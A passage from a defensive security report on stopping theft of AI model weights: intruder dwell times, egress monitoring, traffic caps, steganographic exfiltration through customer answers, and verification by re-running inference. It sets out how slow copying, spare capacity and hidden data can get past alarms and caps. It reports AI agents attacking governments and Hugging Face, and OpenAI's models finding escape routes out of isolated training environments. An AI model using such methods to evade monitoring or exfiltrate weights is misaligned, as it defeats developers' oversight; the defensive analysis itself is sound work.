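RAND gave criminal groups only a 20–40 per cent chance of success through vendors with access to information, yet thefts from suppliers make up much of the public record since 2023. The estimate may still be right, because it describes one attacker pursuing one chosen target, while Cl0p attacked thousands of organisations and kept whatever it got. But it could mislead a developer with dozens of suppliers, any of which could be hit in such a campaign. RAND also scored distillation at only 2 for standard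 state operations, two years before US agencies accused six companies of doing it on an industrial scale.

RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. Both sets of ratings predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Capable agents may have made the hacking scores for less skilled attackers too low, but they don't make it easier to carry a drive out of a guarded building, so the scores for physical access are probably less outdated.

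## How long an intruder goes unnoticed

The time to cut-off, t, is the hardest part of the formula to estimate because almost nobody publishes it. Security companies that investigate break-ins publish dwell times instead, which usually overstate t but show how long intruders can stay before anyone stops them.

### What incident responders found

Three annual reports cover break-ins from 2025: Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026). Each company draws on its own cases.

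| Source | Cases | Median dwell time | Entry to first theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Its investigations of targeted attacks in 2025 | 14 days overall; 122 days for espionage | – |
| Palo Alto Networks | More than 750 major incidents in 2025, at large organisations | – | Median two days; a quarter within 72 minutes |
| Sophos | 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84 per cent from organisations with under 1,000 staff | 3 days | About 79 hours |

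The differences partly reflect who the clients are. More than two-thirds of the Sophos cases came from customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. Their median dwell time was two days, compared with five for organisations that called Sophos in to investigate. Palo Alto Networks' clients are closer in size to a leading AI developer, but none of the samples consists of companies with unusually good security. All of them also omit undiscovered intrusions.

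Spies stay unnoticed much longer than criminals. Mandiant's 122-day median covers espionage cases and North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant tracked in 2025, up from 8 per cent the year before, while financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 per cent. Mandiant thinks the long cases explain why its overall median rose from 11 days to 14.

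The median intruder went unnoticed for 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek, but the fall since then probably overstates how much defenders have improved. In 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, where criminals lock the victim's files and demand payment, the victim first heard of the break-in from the attacker. Someone stealing weights for their own use would not tell the victim, so 122 days is a better guide to that kind of theft than 14 days.

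The median dwell time was also shorter when victims found the intruder themselves (nine days) than when an outsider told them (25 days), according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and 'recovery denial' ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026).

The Palo Alto Networks report's figure of 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, measures how soon theft begins. It shows how little warning a defender may get, but not how long the copying lasts (t). Subtracting the report's two-day median from Mandiant's 14 days would not give t either, because the two figures come from different victims.

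### From theft to discovery

The closest published figure to t comes from Sophos, whose investigators found that theft typically happened 1.87 hours before someone detected the attack. A year earlier, Sophos (2025) put the median gap at 2.7 hours. In 1.87 hours, a thief could copy about 90 GB at the rate seen in the Colonial Pipeline attack, or 840 GB at 1 Gbit/s.

An AI developer shouldn't count on catching a thief within two hours, though. Many of the Sophos cases involved ransomware, and locking a victim's files soon after stealing them makes the attack obvious. The theft can also continue after it is detected, until someone finds the connection and closes it.

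Sophos also found that 79 per cent of thefts took place outside business hours. Nights and weekends make up about 70 per cent of the week, so thieves show only a mild preference for these hours. But a security team fully staffed only from eight to six on weekdays would be short-handed during most thefts.

### Campaigns that lasted months or years

Some state intrusions last far longer than the espionage median. In Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that US authorities attribute to Chinese state hackers, the intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. They install it on network equipment and the systems that host virtual machines, where ordinary security software often can't run. Palo Alto Networks tracked a year-long campaign in which BRICKSTORM hid its communications inside ordinary encrypted web sessions.

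Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, which would cover less than a quarter of a 393-day intrusion. An intruder who sent out 10 GB a day would take 3.9 TB in total, but the surviving logs would cover only 0.9 TB of it. Sophos found that some firewalls kept logs for seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours.

In the SolarWinds campaign, customers began receiving the tampered update in March 2020, and the security company FireEye discovered the tampering that December. US agencies said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing for sabotage, so its dwell time would be a poor estimate of t.

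A reasonable planning range for t is a few hours to three days for a criminal theft from an office network, and two weeks to four months for a patient state intruder. If the state intruder controls equipment that nobody monitors, the range is a year or more. These ranges assume ordinary corporate defences. Good monitoring of the outgoing connection should shorten them, especially for fast copying.

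### What AI agents change

The reports on 2025 found little sign that AI had transformed attacks. Sophos confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a faked video that the target reported. Mandiant still blamed the vast majority of successful intrusions on human and organisational failures. Palo Alto Networks saw a larger effect, and in its simulation an AI-assisted attack reached the point of theft in 25 minutes.

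Espionage groups had begun using AI agents by then. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attackers who used Claude to divide an operation into tasks and hand them to other copies of the model, which carried them out without direct human involvement.

By 2026, attackers were using AI agents to break into government systems. Trend Micro found that one group, supported by an AI agent, had compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that in July up to eight agents spent four days attacking Taiwan's government. They mapped 21 systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records.

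Taiwan's digital ministry said its monitoring units first noticed the activity that same month, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the ministry said the affected agencies had handled the incident. The thieves still took the records, which would total only 250 MB even at 100 KB each.

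AI agents mainly shorten the time an intruder spends exploring before copying starts, which gives defenders less time to catch the intruder. Agents don't make the outgoing connection faster, and they may be easier to notice. Sophos expects unskilled attackers with AI to create more noise, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face left a record of about 17,600 actions in a few days.

Palo Alto Networks blames slow containment partly on manual checks and on confusion over who may act. It recommends, and sells, software that can disconnect machines and cancel stolen credentials without waiting for a person. There is much less public evidence on how much AI has sped up defence than on how much it has sped up attack.

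### How egress monitoring works

Egress monitoring usually starts with flow records, in which network equipment logs the source, destination, time and byte count of each connection, whether or not the connection is encrypted.

Software then compares the records with a baseline, the normal pattern for that machine, account or site. A server that usually sends 20 GB a day and suddenly sends 400 GB stands out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends this approach over lists of known attackers' addresses and programs, which go out of date quickly, and suggests watching especially for unusual bulk requests.

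A list of allowed destinations makes theft easier to detect. If a storage server should only contact two other sites, even a small transfer to any other address is suspicious. Such a list is less useful in an office, where staff visit thousands of websites and may use the same cloud storage service as a thief.

Content inspection examines the data itself, for example by checking that a server meant to send text is sending text. It needs access to the traffic before encryption or after decryption. Even with that access, a thief can disguise the stolen files or encrypt them before sending them.

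When one of these checks fails, the system raises an alert. Someone then has to decide whether the transfer is a theft, a backup or a researcher moving a dataset. Copying continues while they decide and, if it is a theft, until they stop it.

Suppose the flow records arrive after 5 minutes and the software needs another 15 to detect a departure from the baseline. An analyst opens the alert 30 minutes later, then takes 40 minutes to check it and 10 to cut the connection. In those 100 minutes, the thief gets 750 GB at 1 Gbit/s, or 7.5 TB at 10 Gbit/s, which is more than the size of an uncompressed three-trillion-parameter model.

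Cutting the connection automatically when the software raises the alert would reduce t to 20 minutes and the losses to 150 GB and 1.5 TB. The larger loss is still a complete copy of the model at 4 bits per parameter. Very fast connections therefore need an enforced limit on the transfer rate as well as monitoring.

### Why AI traffic is easier and harder to watch

An inference server sends out only answers in a known format. Brown and colleagues point out that this makes its traffic predictable, so even simple inspection can reveal something unusual. A training cluster should be even easier to monitor, because a developer can limit it to a handful of approved outside connections.

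Demand varies a great deal, and Brown and colleagues warn that these normal swings could hide an intruder's activity. The type of output also matters. If a text service normally sends out 3 TB a day, the theft of 1.5 TB of weights in one day would raise its outbound traffic by 50 per cent. If the service also sent 150 TB of images a day, the same theft would add only about 1 per cent.

Large transfers are routine inside the data centre. Loading a 1.5 TB model onto a thousand servers moves 1.5 PB, and saving a single checkpoint can move tens of terabytes. An alarm based only on internal volume would go off constantly, so it is more useful to record which account read the weights and whether an approved job needed them. Volume alarms work better at the outer boundary, where much less data should pass.

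### Detection rates and false alarms

AI developers have not published detection or false-alarm rates for their monitoring of outgoing data. The nearest measurements come from simulated attacks on ordinary companies. Picus Security, which sells such simulations, reported in 2025 that its customers' defences stopped only 3 per cent of attempts to take data out. Across all types of simulated attack, the companies' systems logged 54 per cent but raised alerts for only 14 per cent. A well-secured developer should do better, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

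Palo Alto Networks saw a similar gap in real cases. Evidence of an attack often existed but was spread across separate systems, and in 87 per cent of incidents the company's investigators had to combine two or more sources to work out what had happened.

Making alarms more sensitive produces more false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones because thefts are so rare compared with legitimate transfers. If a developer makes 10,000 outgoing transfers a day and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts get ten false alarms a day. With one real theft a year, they would see 3,650 false alarms for every real one, even if the system never missed a theft. They are then likely to start dismissing alerts quickly. A short list of allowed destinations helps because it leaves fewer transfers to judge.

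### A simple model of detection

Suppose the defender has the same chance, p, of detecting the intruder each day, whatever happened on earlier days. The intruder gets through one day with probability 1 − p, so:

chance of going unnoticed for T days = (1 − p)^T

Brown and colleagues use this model with p at 0.1 per cent a day. They assumed this value rather than measuring it, and call it highly situational. Median dwell times provide a rough check, because each one implies a value of p.

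| Daily chance of detection | Median time unnoticed | Chance of lasting 90 days | Roughly matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 days | 91% | Brown and colleagues' assumption |
| 0.57% | 122 days | 60% | Mandiant's espionage cases |
| 1% | 69 days | 40% | – |
| 5% | 14 days | 1% | All Mandiant's cases |
| 21% | 3 days | Practically zero | Sophos' cases |

By this measure, a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection favours the thief. It implies an average of 1,000 days before detection, about two and a half times the average in Mandiant's BRICKSTORM cases. The real chance could still be that low for states, because the statistics leave out intrusions that nobody ever finds.

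Brown and colleagues' results depend heavily on p, the chance that the thief is detected on any given day. They modelled a thief who hides a 3.6 TB model in a text service's answers. Under the assumptions most favourable to the thief, about 0.6 GB gets out each day. With p at 0.1 per cent, stealing the full model would take 6,000 days and have a 0.2 per cent chance of success. A 4-bit copy would take 1,500 days and succeed 22 per cent of the time. At half a bit per parameter, the theft would take 188 days and succeed 83 per cent of the time, though nobody has shown that a model of this size still works after such heavy compression. Raising p to 1 per cent cuts that 83 per cent to 15 per cent.

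Using one average value of p can also make a defender overconfident. Suppose half of all intruders face a 5 per cent daily chance of detection, and the other half, hiding on unmonitored equipment, face 0.1 per cent. The average is 2.55 per cent, which suggests that 10 per cent of intruders would go unnoticed for 90 days. In fact 46 per cent would, nearly all of them on the unmonitored equipment. Estimating p separately for each route out avoids this mistake.

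### Does copying faster raise the risk?

The model's weakest assumption is that p stays the same however fast the thief copies. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for detection becoming more likely as activity increases.

To drop the assumption, let h(r) be the daily chance of detection when the thief copies r terabytes a day. Taking V terabytes requires V ÷ r days, so:

chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − h(r))^(V ÷ r) ≈ e^(−V × h(r) ÷ r)

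The approximation works when h(r) is small. The result depends on h(r) ÷ r, which is the risk the thief runs per terabyte.

If an intruder copies r terabytes per hour and h is the risk of detection per hour, the risk per terabyte is h/r. If h is constant, copying faster lowers the risk per terabyte. If h is proportional to r, the risk per terabyte is the same at any speed, and only the total volume matters. If h rises faster than r, for example with its square, copying faster raises the risk per terabyte.

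The table applies the exact formula to a 6 TB file. In every row, the daily chance of detection is 5 per cent at 1 TB a day.

| How detection depends on speed | 0.1 TB a day (60 days) | 1 TB a day (6 days) | 3 TB a day (2 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% | 74% | 90% |
| Proportional to the rate | 74% | 74% | 72% |
| Rises with the square of the rate | 97% | 74% | 30% |

*Chance that the thief finishes unnoticed.*

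Anthropic's argument that a model's size helps the defender depends on the last row, where fast copying exposes the thief. But a slow thief in that row still has a 97 per cent chance of success, so alarms triggered by fast copying protect large files only if something also limits the thief's time. The limit might be a deadline, such as the model going out of date, or a steady chance of discovery through routine searches and outside tip-offs.

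Both effects can go into one formula. Let a be the steady daily chance of discovery, and let b × r² be the part that comes from copying speed. The risk per terabyte is then a ÷ r + b × r. It is lowest when the two parts are equal, and its value there is 2√(ab). Even at the best possible speed, the thief's chance of finishing is therefore about:

e^(−2V√(ab))

The chance of stealing a file undetected falls steeply as its size, V, grows, so routine searches and traffic alarms together do protect large files. Suppose searches have a 5 per cent chance of finding the intruder each day, and alarms add another 5 per cent when 65 GB a day is leaving. A thief would have about one chance in ten of getting a 1.5 TB model out, and less than one in ten thousand for a 6 TB one, so compressing the model helps the thief a great deal. Alarms that sensitive are also hard to achieve, since 65 GB a day is an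 average of only 6 Mbit/s.

No public data shows which pattern real monitoring follows. Dwell times can't settle the question because they come without copying rates.

### Setting the alarms

An alarm with a single daily threshold will probably catch transfers above the threshold but not those below it. If the threshold is 100 GB a day, an intruder could take 9 TB in 90 days without setting it off. Adding an alarm at 500 GB over any 30 days would reduce that to about 1.5 TB. The 30-day alarm will flag more legitimate projects, so it works best on systems that normally need to send out little data.

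The totals should cover the whole site as well as each machine and account, to catch a theft split over many connections. Automatically cutting off fast transfers from the most sensitive systems is worth some false alarms, since a wrongly interrupted transfer can usually be restarted.

Slow theft calls for regular searches of records that go back further than the usual 90 days. Keeping every detailed log for years is expensive, but daily totals need little storage. At 100 bytes per entry, a year of them for 10,000 pairs of machines and destinations takes up only 365 MB.

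## Caps on outgoing traffic

An egress cap, an enforced limit on how much data can leave, lowers the usable rate, r, even if nobody notices the theft, whereas an alarm affects only the time to cut-off, t. Under a cap of 10 GB a day, an intruder who stays for 122 days, the median in Mandiant's espionage cases, can take at most 1.22 TB. On an uncapped 1 Gbit/s line, the same intruder could take more than 1,300 TB.

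The table shows the shortest time in which an intruder could take a three-trillion-parameter model if no other traffic used the connection.

| Daily cap | Equivalent steady speed | 1.5 TB (4 bits per parameter) | 6 TB (16 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s | 1.5 days | 6 days |
| 100 GB | 9.3 Mbit/s | 15 days | 60 days |
| 10 GB | 0.93 Mbit/s | 150 days | 600 days |
| 1 GB | 0.09 Mbit/s | 4 years | 16 years |

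Caps protect only large files, since even 1 GB a day would let out a million lines of code in about an hour.

If a developer caps outgoing traffic in software, an intruder who gains an administrator's access can remove the cap. That access doesn't let the intruder exceed the maximum speed of the connection's hardware.

### From proposal to practice

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt proposed an ambitious version of the idea, which would keep the total data that ever leaves the inference servers below the size of the weights. Even an intruder with complete control of the servers could not then send out a whole model.

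Whether a cap can work depends on how much text a model writes over its lifetime. Greenblatt expected a developer's best model to write about as many tokens as it has parameters, or at most a few orders of magnitude more. A developer that spent far more computing on running a model than on training it would usually have done better to train a stronger one. Prompts don't count towards the total because they are incoming traffic.

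In one example, a future model with 100 TB of weights writes a short book for everyone on Earth, 800 trillion tokens in all. If compression reduced each token to a tenth of a bit, the books would take up only 10 TB.

Greenblatt guessed there was a 25 per cent chance that caps could cheaply force thieves to use physical methods, such as carrying out a drive, and a 60 per cent chance that caps and compression would be a useful layer of defence, even without a strong guarantee. Greenblatt had spent 30 to 50 hours on the question and did not claim to be a security expert.

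Later figures make the lifetime limit look harder to achieve for a popular model. The weights of leading models probably take up a few terabytes rather than 100 TB, and traffic has grown. OpenAI's API handled 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, including prompts. If a tenth of those tokens were output, the API would produce 800 trillion output tokens in about two and a half years. Even at a tenth of a bit per token, 10.8 GB would leave each day, and the total would pass 1.5 TB in less than five months. Several models share that traffic, so the total for the most valuable one would be smaller.

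The rate limits that Anthropic announced in May 2025 are less ambitious. The company described these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before being detected became very difficult. Introducing the limits also forced the company to work out how data leaves its internal systems. The announcement gives no rate, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how long a theft would take.

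The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which sets a physical cap on data leaving each weight enclave, is mainly for a developer approaching fully automated AI research. Such a developer would get more value from using its models internally than from serving customers, so it would have much less data to send out. A physical cap works well only when the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, so a public service that sends out terabytes a day needs other controls too.

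The cap makes it harder to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates to the weights. A full update for a three-trillion-parameter model takes up 6 TB at 16 bits, as much as the weights themselves, so a cap that keeps the weights from leaving would also block the updates. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that for some kinds of training, sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media. They leave open whether any long-distance connection can be secure enough against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

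### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI has gone further than a cap for one part of its network and cut off live internet access during the training of its most advanced models. It announced the change on 23 October 2026 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that by then the company had resumed reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the models now use a stored copy of the web.

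OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a fuller account that covers research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

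In 35 seconds, a 10 Gbit/s connection carries about 44 GB, a small part of a 1.5 TB model. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system gives the order. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm or pause the activity. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the same connection could carry 4.5 TB in that hour. OpenAI designed these measures to contain its own models, and stopping a model's output would not necessarily stop a human intruder from copying files.

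Taking the training cluster offline removes the easiest route for stealing its data, if the isolation holds. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, they found new paths to the internet, ways out of hardened virtual machines and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. A physical cap on outgoing traffic would limit how much data could leave through undiscovered gaps like these. OpenAI's August statement describes isolation and monitoring but no cap.

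These controls apply to research. The servers that answer customers still need an open connection.

### Spare capacity

The cap on a public service must exceed its average traffic, because demand rises and falls during the day. Suppose a text service sends out 3 TB a day, averaging 125 GB an hour and reaching 200 GB in the busiest hour. A cap of 220 GB an hour would allow 5.28 TB a day, leaving 2.28 TB unused. A thief who used all of this spare capacity could take a 1.5 TB model in about 16 hours.

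A thief who used the whole cap would finish in about seven hours, but customers would get no answers and the developer would notice almost immediately. A thief who wanted to avoid a visible failure could therefore use only the spare capacity, plus whatever they could hide inside normal answers.

Adding a daily limit of 3.3 TB would cut the spare capacity to 0.3 TB a day and stretch the theft to five days. The developer would have to raise this limit as traffic grew. If traffic doubled and the margin stayed at 10 per cent, the spare capacity would double, while the model might stay the same size.

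The developer can make spare capacity much less useful to a thief by letting data out only in answer to logged requests and checking that each answer has the expected format. The thief then has to disguise the weights as answers.

### Weights hidden in customers' answers

Brown and colleagues modelled this kind of theft, with the thief collecting the answers through fake customer accounts. The time it takes is:

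days needed = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the output each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

For a model like GPT-4, the paper sets M at 28.8 trillion bits (1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each), N at up to 200,000 and s at up to 0.1. E is 240,000 bits, or ten pages of text per user per day. With N and s at their upper limits, the thief receives 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion hidden bits a day, or 0.6 GB. That is 1/5,000 of what a service sends out if 100 million users each receive ten pages a day.

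The table applies the formula to their four types of service. The last column uses their 32-fold compression, which leaves half a bit per parameter.

| Daily output per user | Hidden data per day | Full size (3.6 TB) | 4 bits per parameter | Half a bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 1,500 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 29 days | 3.7 days |
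| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 1.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 56 minutes | 7 minutes |

At the assumed chance of detection of 0.1 per cent a day, the full-size theft succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time through text alone but 89 per cent of the time through images. Better monitoring helps mainly against slower thefts. If the daily chance of detection rose to 5 per cent, the full-size theft through images would almost always fail, but the 3.7-day version would still succeed about 83 per cent of the time.

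Most of these inputs are assumptions, and the estimate changes in proportion to each. A three-trillion-parameter model would take 10,000 days to steal through text at full size, or 2,500 days at 4 bits per parameter. The 32-fold compression is unproven at this scale.

The limit of 200,000 accounts comes from a judgement that a thief could control at most 0.2 per cent of 100 million users without attracting attention. By the same reasoning, a thief could control up to two million accounts on a service with a billion daily users, and every time in the table would fall by a factor of ten.

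The number of accounts may matter less than how heavily the thief uses them. Brown and colleagues assumed that every user receives ten pages a day, but a business that runs coding agents can receive far more. If each account received 4 MB a day (about a million tokens), 1,500 accounts would receive as much text as the 200,000 in their model. At $10 per million tokens, this would cost $15,000 a day, or about $2.8 million over 188 days. A state could afford that, but the spending might expose the thief, because the developer would have 1,500 large customers to examine instead of 200,000 small ones.

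The hidden share, s, comes from research that fitted up to 5 bits of hidden data into a word of about 40 bits, though answers carrying that much might read oddly. Greenblatt expected thieves to have trouble hiding data this way, because real users would notice strange or poor answers, and it would be hard to generate enough fake traffic to avoid relying on real users. For simplicity, Brown and colleagues used the same share, a tenth, for images, voice and video, though these may be able to hide more.

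The rows with images, voice and video also assume that the server holding the weights can send all that data. Brown and colleagues suggest producing the media on other machines, so that the language model's server sends them only the model's own output. The cap on that server could then be as low as for a text service. This would not work for a single model that generates images or speech itself.

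A slow theft also gives the defender time to change the stored weights. The defender can rearrange or rotate them in ways that leave the model's behaviour the same, so that pieces copied on different days no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues tested one such defence and found that standard matrix calculations could largely undo it. After putting a single recovered layer from a small model into an even smaller one, they restored its usefulness with only tens of training steps. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so the defence might still add some delay.

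### Checking answers against a trusted re-run

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* contrasts traffic caps, which measure only the amount and rate of traffic, with network taps, which can record what was sent so that the work can be re-run to check it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimated that tapping a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the site, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the much faster connections inside it would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, or $20 million to $150 million.

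*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes how re-running a model could expose weights hidden in its answers. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. If the developer records the seed, the starting value for those random numbers, a second copy of the model should make nearly the same choices. The service logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server re-runs a random sample. A thief who hides data by changing the words will often choose tokens that the copy on the trusted server would not have chosen.

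Runs can differ slightly even when no one has tampered with them. Computers round numbers, and a chip may add them in a different order when it is busy, which occasionally changes the token chosen. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could change in this way. The method scores each token by how plausibly rounding could explain it and flags those that score too low. It also checks whether a flagged token was among the model's few most likely candidates, since an unlikely one could carry more hidden data.

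Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, hidden data could take up less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' capacity, which would slow a thief at least 200-fold. They calculated this limit from the tokens the check would accept, so it does not depend on how a thief hides the data.

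The paper says that the time to steal a 1 TB model through "1000Gb" of daily traffic would rise from about one day to more than 200. These figures are correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes. It normally means gigabits, which would make the starting time eight days. The 200-fold ratio is the same either way.

The other inconsistency affects how practical the method is. The abstract gives a false-alarm rate below one in a hundred, while the list of contributions gives one in ten thousand. If the rate is per token, as the method's scores are, a 500-token answer would contain an average of five false flags at one in a hundred. At one in ten thousand, about one answer in 20 would contain any. At either rate, the developer would have to look for accounts or machines with unusually many flags. Rinberg and colleagues leave the rule for combining flags to the security team.

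The 200-fold slowdown also assumes a thief who could otherwise use all of the output. The thief in the model by Brown and colleagues uses only a tenth, so a cut to 0.5 per cent would slow the theft roughly 20-fold. The 188-day theft through text would then take about 3,750 days and, at their detection rate, have a 2 per cent chance of success.

Checking answers takes less compute than producing them, because a model can process a finished answer in one pass instead of token by token, typically three to ten times faster. The developer also needs to check only a sample. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, 460 random checks give a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, however many answers the service sends. If only 0.2 per cent do, the same chance takes about 2,300 checks. Investigators would need more than one suspicious answer to tell a theft from rounding, and catching 100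 at the 1 per cent level would take about 12,500 checks.

The method fails if an intruder controls the logs, the checking server, the choice of samples or the seeds, all of which Rinberg and colleagues assume are secure. An intruder who controlled the seeds, for example, could send a message by picking ones that produce the desired words, and the re-run would match perfectly. Data hidden in the timing of answers would also escape the check.

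The tested models are about a hundredth the size of a leading model. Many services also speed up their models by having a smaller model draft the answer, and some versions of that technique would leave more room for hidden data. The check detects a theft only after the answers have been sent, unless the developer holds them until they pass.

### Making legitimate answers smaller

A developer can lower the cap if its normal answers take up less space. Greenblatt proposed placing copies of a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, both inside and outside the capped area. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer. Tokens to which it assigns a very high probability take almost no data to send, and less likely tokens take more. A machine outside the capped area uses its copy to rebuild the exact answer and passes it to the customer.

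In a small experiment for the same article, Fabien Roger trained smaller models to predict the answers of larger ones. This compressed the answers to less than 1 bit per token, compared with about 32 bits for plain text. The larger models always output their most likely token, which made their answers easier to predict than those of many real services. Even so, reaching 0.1 bits per token, as in the example of a book for everyone, seemed unlikely without further measures.

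*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of shrinking model outputs. The last column applies the paper's figures to the service that sends out 3 TB of text a day.

| Method | Compressed size | 3 TB becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compression software | about 33% | 1 TB |
| Earlier methods using a language model, on text like Wikipedia | about 10% | 300 GB |
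| Compressing the shortest of ten candidate answers | 6.3% | 190 GB |
| Rewriting the answer briefly, then compressing it | 3.4–3.9% | 100–120 GB |

Giving the predicting model small add-ons trained on particular kinds of text also roughly halved the compressed size, without changing the text. Choosing or rewriting answers for compressibility does change what customers receive, though it did not lower the quality of answers on the coding and maths tests used.

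If outgoing text were compressed to 10 per cent of its original size, the service with a 10 per cent daily margin would have 30 GB to spare instead of 300 GB. A thief would need 50 days to send a 1.5 TB model through it, or 125 days if rewriting the text brought it down to 4 per cent. The developer would have to run the weaker model on both sides for every answer, which uses computing power and could delay replies. Images, voice and video would shrink much less than text.

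The "10 bits" in the title refer to a more extreme method. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer, asks a larger one, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revises the draft. A copy of the small model inside the capped area can generate the same questions, so only the ten replies have to be sent out. The method solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that Haiku got wrong but a larger model got right on the easier tests, and 7 to 38 per cent of such problems on the harder ones.

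Haiku made most of that improvement without the ten bits. In a control experiment, it answered its own questions and achieved at least three-quarters of the recovery rate on every test. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it did better alone (10.8 per cent) than with Opus's answers (6.9 per cent). The largest gain from Opus was about 9 percentage points, in geometry. A cap based on ten bits per answer would remove much of what customers pay for in the larger model, so a developer shouldn't use that figure.

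The compression results also cast doubt on the assumption that a tenth of the text can carry hidden data. A single answer, not selected for shortness, compressed to 7.3 per cent of its size. Hidden data can't exceed the information in the text without measurably changing its normal statistical pattern, so a careful thief could use at most about 7 per cent.

### Several sites, and ways around the cap

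A cap on outgoing traffic has to cover the whole site, because small caps on individual machines can add up to a large total. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of a model. If each server had a cap of 1 Mbit/s, together they could send 10 Gbit/s, enough to leak a 1.5 TB model in 20 minutes.

The same problem arises between sites. If a developer serves a model from 20 sites, each with 30 GB a day to spare, a thief who controlled all 20 could take 600 GB a day and have the whole model in two and a half days instead of 50. Controlling all 20 is harder if they have separate administrators and passwords.

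The developer also has to send each new model from the training site to those sites. At 30 GB a day, one delivery would take 50 days, so the developer must use a faster connection or ship encrypted drives. Greenblatt favours moving the weights physically, which would allow even stricter limits at the training site than at the inference sites. Any faster connection has its own r, so it needs a separate line in the estimate.

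A watermark could help identify the site that leaked a stolen model. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit label, enough to record the time and place of each copy, in the weights of one layer. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after training the model further. They did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

To stop people from carrying drives out of the building, Greenblatt would give it one entrance, search everyone who leaves, and have maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch each other. Forcing thieves to enter the building would still be a large gain, since RAND's scores suggest that physical access is much harder for criminal groups than ordinary hacking.

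An intruder who controls the servers can also run the model there for their own purposes, without stealing the weights. The model's answers would fit under any cap that lets customers' answers through. Greenblatt considered this much less harmful than losing the weights, and it would end once the developer shut the intruder out.

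## Access controls and insiders

Access controls mainly reduce the reachable data, A, by limiting what each account, machine or person can read. They also affect whether a stolen terabyte contains a model or old chat logs.

The table describes a hypothetical developer with 800 TB of checkpoints, 30 TB of finished weights, a year of logs at 5 TB a day (1,825 TB), and 1 TB of code and documents. An intruder has taken over an engineer's account and copies data for three days at 1 Gbit/s, enough to send 32.4 TB. Each row adds a change to the ones made in the rows above.

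| Change | Reachable data (A) | Time to copy it all | Loss in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the account can read everything | 2,656 TB | 246 days | 32.4 TB |
| Checkpoints moved to a separate network | 1,856 TB | 172 days | 32.4 TB |
| Weights usable but not readable | 1,826 TB | 169 days | 32.4 TB |
| Logs kept for 30 days instead of 365 | 151 TB | 14 days | 32.4 TB |
| Account limited to 5 per cent of the logs and a tenth of the code | 7.6 TB | 17 hours | 7.6 TB |

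The first three changes cut A by 94 per cent but don't reduce the volume stolen, because the intruder can still read more than the 32.4 TB there is time to copy. The volume falls only when A drops below that amount. However, the changes do put the checkpoints and weights out of reach, so the developer loses logs and code instead of several models.

### What each control changes

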